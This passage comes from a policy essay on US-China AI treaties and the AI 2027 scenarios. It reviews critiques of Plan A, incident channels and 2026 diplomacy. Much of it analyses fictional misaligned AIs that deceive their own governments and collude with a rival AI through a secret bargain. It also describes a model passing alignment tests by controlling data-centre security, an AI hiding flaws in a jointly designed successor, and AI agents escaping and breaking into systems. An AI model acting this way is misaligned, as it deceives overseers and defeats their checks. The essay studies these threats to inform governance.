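Human survival in these scenarios depends on at least one side's AI being aligned, because an aligned AI can demand that the others leave people alone. The length of the American lead doesn't determine survival, since the lead is longest in the race ending, where everyone dies.

An aligned AI may still deceive other governments. Safer-4 tells its own government the truth but helps to deceive China's. A country negotiating with a rival's AI would therefore gain little from proof that the AI was aligned, if "aligned" meant that it did what the rival wanted.

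None of the scenarios includes a Chinese AI that is loyal to China. If both sides' AIs were aligned, neither would betray its government, and they might negotiate a treaty whose public terms were the real ones. Supporters of AI brokers hope for this case, and because the scenarios omit it, they provide little evidence that it would fail. They also omit the reverse of the slowdown ending, a case in which China's AI is aligned but America's is not and might betray the US government.

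The scenarios come from one small group and share many assumptions, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. In *AI 2027*, American companies have seven times as much compute as China, while the real figure in 2026 was about 16 times. With less compute, China would have less to bargain with but more reason to act early.

CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* describes five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or progress levels off, and in whether one actor or many control the strongest systems. If progress levelled off before superintelligence, people would still have to negotiate the treaty themselves.

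Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend either ending of *AI 2027*. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible, then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. They admit that the resulting slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain goes from catching Agent-4 to building an aligned successor in about three months, makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. The group's later proposal, Plan A, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

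### Would superintelligences bargain or fight?

Gatlen Culp's *AI 2027 Response* gives the most direct criticism of the deal between the AIs. Culp accepts that the AIs might have good reason to cooperate. In his example, a fight between Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI has a 50 percent chance of destroying both, a 40 percent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10 percent chance of leaving DeepCent's AI in control. If each AI cared only about its expected share, both would rather accept any division that gave Agent-5 between 40 and 90 percent than fight.

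The weaker AI has bargaining power because it can do a lot of damage before it loses. Culp points out that the AI might persuade China to threaten American laboratories or bomb data centres. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 also has a reason to hurry, because its help is valuable only while China is still dangerous, and the American lead is growing.

For the same reason, Safer-4 might do better to wait. If it could be sure China would stay peaceful for another year, it might defeat DeepCent-2 without conceding anything. The bargain makes sense for Safer-4 only if avoiding the risk of war during that year is worth more than the share of space it gives up. Since China is openly considering war, the bargain seems reasonable, though the story doesn't establish how much Safer-4 had to concede.

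Culp thinks the AIs might prefer a lottery to a joint successor. Agent-5 would have an 80 percent chance of surviving and taking control, and DeepCent's AI a 20 percent chance. Each would be twice as likely to end up in control as in a fight, and neither would have to trust a new AI with its goals. But the lottery has a commitment problem too, as Culp concedes. The loser would have to let itself be deleted, and someone would have to make sure that it had not hidden a copy.

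### Could each AI trust the joint design?

Building Consensus-1 together is supposed to remove the need for trust, since each AI can examine the design before its country installs it. That works best if the AIs are equally good at finding flaws. In the race ending, DeepCent-2 is only slightly better than people in early 2028, and Agent-5 is far beyond the best human geniuses by the middle of the year. Agent-5 could probably hide a flaw that DeepCent-2 would miss. Culp compares this to a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. The weaker AI would demand a better deal to offset the risk of being cheated, and the stronger one might refuse to offer one.

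The AIs are much closer in capability in the slowdown ending. In February 2028, Safer-3 makes AI research 200 times as fast and DeepCent-1 makes it 150 times as fast. DeepCent-2 would therefore have a better chance of checking Safer-4's work, unless the gap grew a lot by July.

Another difficulty is that an AI's goals may be spread throughout its network, which would make them hard to copy into a new one. Culp guesses there is a 90 percent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to transfer its values accurately. He also doubts that Agent-4 could align even its own successor within a month, which it does in the race ending. An AI that saw a risk in building its own successor would presumably see a greater risk in building one with a rival. Culp says his probabilities are intuitions, so the exact numbers mean little, but the concern is sound.

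The problem is more serious in the race ending, where Consensus-1 has to inherit a mixture of two AIs' goals, than in the slowdown ending, where it only has to enforce a treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that anyone who can align a superintelligence to a company's written rules can also align it to a treaty. Written terms are probably easier to agree on and test than a mixture of goals, although Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 would still have to make sure that Consensus-1 obeyed the terms.

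Even in the scenario with three AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are only fairly certain that they have built their secret bargain into Consensus-1. They go ahead because the alternative is a war they would probably lose. Governments might accept a guarantor whose reliability is uncertain for the same reason.

A commenter in the forum thread *genericmodel's shortform* suggests that a joint design could be safer than a single country's AI. If each racing country has a 90 percent chance of building a misaligned AI, the chance that both do is 81 percent, which the commenter treats as the chance that Consensus-1 is misaligned. Another commenter questions the formula. It assumes that the two failures are independent, but DeepCent learned a great deal from an OpenBrain model it had stolen, so a mistake by one could easily recur in the other. It also assumes that one aligned parent is enough. In the other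 two scenarios, one aligned parent saves people's lives but still has to give the misaligned ones part of the universe.

### Would people let AIs do this?

Some critics think people would have more power to resist than the scenarios allow. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the story assumes the leading AI will rapidly gain godlike economic and destructive powers. He expects AI to develop more slowly than it does in the story, and says his objections are stronger the longer it takes. If people had good defences against engineered diseases and cyberattacks by then, a treacherous Consensus-1 might not be able to carry out its plan.

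In the discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo challenges Buterin to write his own scenario showing how the misaligned AIs would fail after convincing political and corporate leaders to trust them. This is a fair request, because defences do little good if the AIs run them. But it doesn't answer Buterin's objection, which is partly about whether the AIs would become that powerful before anyone else could prepare.

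In *LessDoom*, Sergey argues that a variety of AIs would monitor each other and report misbehaviour to people. He thinks a rogue AI could get the others to help only if they were all misaligned in the same way. The scenarios contain a good counterexample to this second claim, since Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 want somewhat different things but each would rather share power than fight. The scenarios fit his first claim better, because once Elara-3 is in the negotiations, the American government learns the real terms and people survive.

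Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised other doubts about the scenario with three AIs. One thought it overestimated how willing governments would be to let AIs negotiate for them. Another thought it was too optimistic about Consensus-1, predicting that the AI would come to see human leaders as a threat to stability and leave them with only an illusion of control. This prediction assumes that Consensus-1 would care more about stability than about the terms it was built to enforce, which is possible if its makers got its goals slightly wrong.

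In the scenario, leaders accept Consensus-1 for three reasons. The main alternative is war, the AIs are far better at deceiving people than people are at catching them, and the leaders think the treaty covers much less than it does. Only the last would be easy to fix, by keeping the treaty short, but a short text wouldn't reveal what else the AIs had put into Consensus-1.

### Why China could not check its own AI

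At the June 2028 summit in the slowdown ending, American diplomats warn the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned. They offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model. China refuses, suspecting a trick. An American government that wanted China to slow down would give this warning whether or not it was true, so China learns little from it. Handing over the model would also give away China's most valuable secret.

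The Americans then offer tests designed by Safer-4, which China can run in its own data centres. Chinese officials have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. But DeepCent-2 effectively controls security at those data centres and may have interfered. A misaligned model that controlled the computers would also have passed, so the result is almost no evidence that DeepCent-2 is aligned.

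The White House could have told China about the secret bargain in July, but it had strong reasons not to, and China might not have believed it. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider whether American leaders could have used an AI lie detector to prove they were telling the truth. China would not have trusted an American detector, and DeepCent-2 could have sabotaged a Chinese one.

China had a better chance in December 2027, before it relied so heavily on its AI. OpenBrain had caught Agent-4 by isolating old copies of it and asking each the same questions. The copies couldn't coordinate their answers, so they contradicted each other. China could have tried this on its own model without showing the model to any Americans. It already suspected that the model had the same fault as Agent-4, but it had fewer alignment experts than OpenBrain and thought any delay would leave it further behind.

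China wanted a mutual slowdown that month, which would have given it time to run the test. When the talks failed, DeepCent chose a quick alignment method that seemed to work, and then built DeepCent-2.

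## Agreements that governments could make before AIs do the negotiating

People could more easily control a deal made a few years before the failed talks in *AI 2027*, because they would write the terms themselves and their AI systems would probably be too weak to arrange a secret bargain. Plan A, whose verification methods are described earlier, is the most detailed proposal for such a deal.

### The bargain in Plan A

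The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments jointly delay it until 2040.

By 2029 in the story, the United States has a significant lead in AI and enough extra compute to widen it. China fears being left helpless, so it has a reason to open its data centres to American auditors. In return, it gets access to the best algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. The United States gives up much of its lead, but it gets to see what Chinese laboratories are doing and has more time to learn how to align a superintelligence before anyone builds one.

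Under the plan, the United States and China would each put data centres where the other could easily destroy them. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* mentions Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. Either country could wreck the other's AI industry, but only if it was willing to lose its own.

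Under one possible agreement, each government would regulate the companies on its own territory, and a consortium of countries would decide what to ban everywhere. It would ban a training method if most countries, weighted by bargaining power, considered it unsafe. An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes an example set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way to build AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban because tests before release would reveal little about a model that kept changing afterwards. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they threaten and yell at each other. Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too, and regulators work out the details.

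In this example, the two leaders make the bargain, and no AI adviser appears. The plan predicts that most of the economy will run on AI by then, so both leaders' staffs would presumably consult AI.

AI development continues under Plan A, but the aim is to go slowly enough for alignment research to stay ahead. Companies keep releasing models, though the consortium wants these models to be bad at AI research. At one point, the consortium pauses work on new capabilities.

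According to Friedman, the people who wrote the plan individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They think there is about a 48 percent chance that the deal would break down or be badly weakened in its first decade. If the first figure covers only reaching a deal, the chance of reaching one that lasts ten years without being badly weakened is roughly 2 to 8 percent.

The plan may be the best one available even if its odds are poor, though the AI Futures Project conceded in discussion that a harsher alternative, Plan S, might be even better. Plan S would try to delay superintelligence by more than 25 years. Another participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, which might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. This approach would avoid the growing stock of chips that Tom Davidson called "dry tinder."

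### Terms that both capitals could accept

Friedman's main objection is that Washington would refuse any terms China would accept. Access to American methods and time to catch up would make a deal attractive to Beijing, but Washington is least likely to concede these. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Inspections wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because they can only show whether a country is keeping a deal.

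Suppose winning the race is worth 100 and each country would spend 10 on racing. The United States thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, and China thinks its own chance is 50 percent. The United States therefore expects a net gain of 70 from racing and China expects 40, so each will insist on at least that much in a deal. Those demands add up to 110, so no division of the prize would satisfy both countries, even with perfect inspections.

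If both also believed that the race had a 20 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that left nothing for anyone, America would settle for 54 and China for 30, leaving 16 to bargain over. If only China believed in the danger, America would demand 70 and China 30, leaving nothing to bargain over.

Friedman is right that verification can't create a bargain. Shared fear might, and Plan A depends on governments feeling it in time. Friedman says Plan A expects the Chinese Communist Party to change its mind about superintelligence once the stakes become evident. He thinks Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect.

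China might also not think it is losing. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads the United States in batteries, industrial robots, mid-range drones and many other products, and may not see an eight-month lag in AI as fatal. One of Plan A's authors replied that this would weaken China's reasons for a deal but strengthen America's, since the side that is falling behind usually wants a deal more. That is fair, but a deal still requires both countries to want the same terms at the same time.

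Friedman adds that Plan A would require each state to behave like the other. The United States would have to direct private companies the way China can, despite Congress, the courts and the firms that own the data centres. China would have to accept independent audits and limits on the Party's discretion that are credible to outsiders.

### Disputes and surveillance

The strongest objection in *Is it Actually a Deal?* is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. A country that lost an argument would have to give in, keep arguing, or wreck both economies.

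Threatening to destroy everything is a poor way to enforce small rules. Suppose each country's data centres are worth 100 to it, and using a forbidden training method is worth 5. Neither country would sacrifice its own data centres over a breach worth 5, so the threat would not be credible, and a country could get away with one small breach after another.

The threat might be more believable in a dispute about something else. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by getting both countries' chips destroyed. False alarms are also a danger because experts might disagree about whether a rival's AI was becoming dangerous. Friedman points out that states would also be tempted to seize or destroy the exposed data centres early, unlike nuclear weapons that can survive an attack.

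One author replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome something better. The author argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present race, even if governments had to improvise in each dispute. The critic answered that a government would be exchanging a vague danger for a definite one. Smaller penalties would help. For example, a country caught running 1,000 undeclared chips might have to switch off 10,000 declared ones.

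Plan A could also let governments see most of what people do with AI. Some services promise zero data retention, which means the company keeps no record of what its customers ask. The plan would cap such services at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. The equivalent of another 100 million could offer partial privacy, and up to 100 billion would offer none. At those limits, about a millionth of the computing power would provide full privacy.

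The plan's author replied that the plan could work with much more private computing. The author thought people would be worse off without a deal, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. Another reader objected that governments powerful enough to carry out the plan could easily leave out its privacy rules. The plan would not make either country punish the other for spying on its own citizens.

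### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Diplomacy so far has been much less ambitious. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. Shortly before the Washington summit, the countries' trade negotiators held what China's Commerce Ministry called a first dialogue on AI, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The ministry apparently didn't count the earlier talks in Geneva. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue. Keeping AI within the trade talks makes it easier to exchange safety measures for chip exports, but trade officials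 have no authority over the armed forces.

At the September summit, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of dialogue by November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The White House said the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI) (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Trump administration now uses this term for AI in general, so its promises about "SI" are not specifically about machines more intelligent than people.

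Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 promise because it covers weapons of every kind.

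Bessent's account is the main evidence that the United States and China agreed on human control of military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major military action or how much human involvement is enough. A general would have been involved whether they approved each of 1,000 targets picked by AI or only the operation as a whole.

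Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips, and China objected. Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead because any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, overlooking the American AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the round took place or what came of it. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

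### An incident line and safety in parallel

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If he is right, governments should concentrate on steps that need little trust.

The incident channel is the most developed of these. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the same article, asks how either government could assure the other that AI agents found inside its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. A phone call would not be enough, since an attacker would also claim it was an accident. Suppose American agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company. If Washington told Beijing which computers the agents were using and how to block them, its explanation would be more convincing, because a real attacker would not want to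 stop its own attack.

The channel will also be of little use until the governments agree on what to report. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer the call. Even a prompt warning could achieve nothing if the officials who received it had no authority over the laboratories.

The countries' armed forces have more practice at this. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), defence officials met twice in November, once about crisis communication and once about unsafe encounters. They were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but progress had been slow.

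The two countries could also each impose similar AI safety rules on their own companies without a treaty. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent seemed open to part of this in a speech on 10 November, when he said that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

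Chinese experts seem more willing to accept common safety standards than a slowdown. After Amodei and Altman published essays on 30 November calling for more caution, several experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected slowing down, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development mattered most. He wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

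Parallel rules need no inspectors, and a country would benefit from many of them whatever its rival did. If China tested its AI better for misalignment, for example, the AI would be less likely to escape and harm people in either China or the United States. But a government would find it hard to maintain a rule that delayed its companies by months if the rival's companies ignored theirs. Parallel rules can therefore make a race somewhat safer, but they do little to slow it.

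Plan A lists smaller measures for governments to adopt sooner. One would limit how much better a company's internal models could be than its released ones. This would make it harder for a laboratory to gain a large lead in secret and give rivals less reason to suspect one.

### Conditional limits and ways out

Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" AI rules, but not to ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. A conditional treaty might suit him better than an immediate limit, because it would restrict nobody until an agreed event occurred. For example, the United States and China might agree to both stop training larger models as soon as either country's AI could do a month of AI research without human help.

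Governments might find it easier to agree on fair terms for a conditional treaty while neither country is certain which of them will be ahead. But the first country to meet the treaty's condition would have the most to gain by denying it. Its own laboratories would hold the evidence and could delay the test. Inspectors would therefore need access before the condition was met, so even a conditional treaty would require some openness from the start.

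This differs from the mutually conditional laws described earlier, which take effect as soon as both countries have passed them. A treaty could combine the two conditions, requiring each country to stop only if the dangerous ability had appeared and the other country was stopping too.

Governments would also want to know how they could leave an agreement. Friedman recommends withdrawal periods. Suppose two countries would each need four months to restart the training they had stopped. If one could prepare in secret and leave overnight, it would get a four-month head start. If it had to give six months' notice and obey the limits in the meantime, the other would have time to prepare.

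A clause that lets countries withdraw after a notice period gives a government that has lost faith in the treaty an alternative to cheating, though it can't restrain a country that is willing to cheat. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The notice period can't be too long, because a country that had to wait six months to leave might violate the treaty if AGI seemed three months away.

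It is also hard to decide when the limits should end if everything goes well. If the treaty lasted until superintelligence was safe, the leading country would have a reason to declare it safe once its own model was ready. A fixed end date would be clearer, but each side would prepare for the race that followed. It might be better to relax the limits one step at a time, whenever both countries' experts accepted the results of agreed tests. Either side could then block the next step, so the country that was behind might object until it caught up.

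Friedman wants governments to begin with narrow, reversible commitments. They might notify each other of large training runs, let inspectors into some declared civilian data centres, and relax some export controls in return. He would treat something like Plan A as a distant possibility. But if Plan A is right that superintelligence could arrive in 2030, a gradual process that took ten years to reach serious limits would be too late.

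### What other states could do

The United States and China could not carry out a large deal alone, because both depend on Taiwan's chip factories and on chip-printing machines from the Dutch company ASML. If the countries in this supply chain agreed to sell only to data centres that accepted inspections, a secret project would have great difficulty growing.

Plan A says that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy". Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others to bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology. The Dutch government already takes an independent line. It issued a joint statement with China supporting international rules on military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen,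 also opposed an American bill that would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, saying that export controls were his own country's decision.

Countries that host data centres have leverage too. Chinese companies rent American chips elsewhere in Asia, and the governments there could require operators to report who rents the chips and how much computing they use. A country trusted by both sides could supply inspectors or guard the sealed computers that check compliance. Beijing might more readily admit a Singaporean or Swiss inspector than an American one, though it would still worry about whom the inspector talked to afterwards.

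Other states would probably want a say in the rules. *Is it Actually a Deal?* expresses doubt that China would join a consortium in which democracies could outvote it. Giving both the United States and China a veto would solve that problem, but a practice would then remain legal if only one of them considered it dangerous.

### The politics of a deal

Both governments would have to fear the race itself, as well as losing it, before they agreed to a serious limit. In *Bessent*, an article for The Epoch Times, Frudd (2026) quotes Trump saying that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and then that "whoever wins SI wins". At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called the technology "almost completely good". He seems to worry more about losing the race than about losing control of the technology. An accident could change that faster than an argument would, as one did for the American companies that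 paused in 2026.

A deal would also be easier if neither side expected to win. In the earlier example, the two countries' demands added up to 110 because the United States was so confident of winning. If it thought its chance was 50 percent, the demands would add up to 80, leaving room for a deal even if neither country feared a catastrophe. But if a deal failed, two evenly matched countries would be in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in many formal models.

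Otherwise, the leader would have to be willing to trade some of its lead for safety. Chan thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. The same confidence means he would demand more in return for giving up any of that lead. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, says that the United States does not want to strangle China and might "make a deal of some kind", but he also insists on a balance of power that favours the United States.

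Neither leader could keep a long agreement going by himself. An American president can sign some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can abandon them, and any ten-year agreement would span at least two presidential elections. American opinion on AI is also divided. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now the chief AI officer at Meta, warned that people might lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

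Xi does not face voters, but he would have to persuade officials who see technological self-reliance as essential to the Party's survival. If he changed his mind about a deal, other countries might get little warning. American politics is more public, so Beijing would probably get warning of a US withdrawal, but it would also have more reason to expect one. Friedman therefore wants a deal to include, from the beginning, domestic laws that can survive a change of leader.
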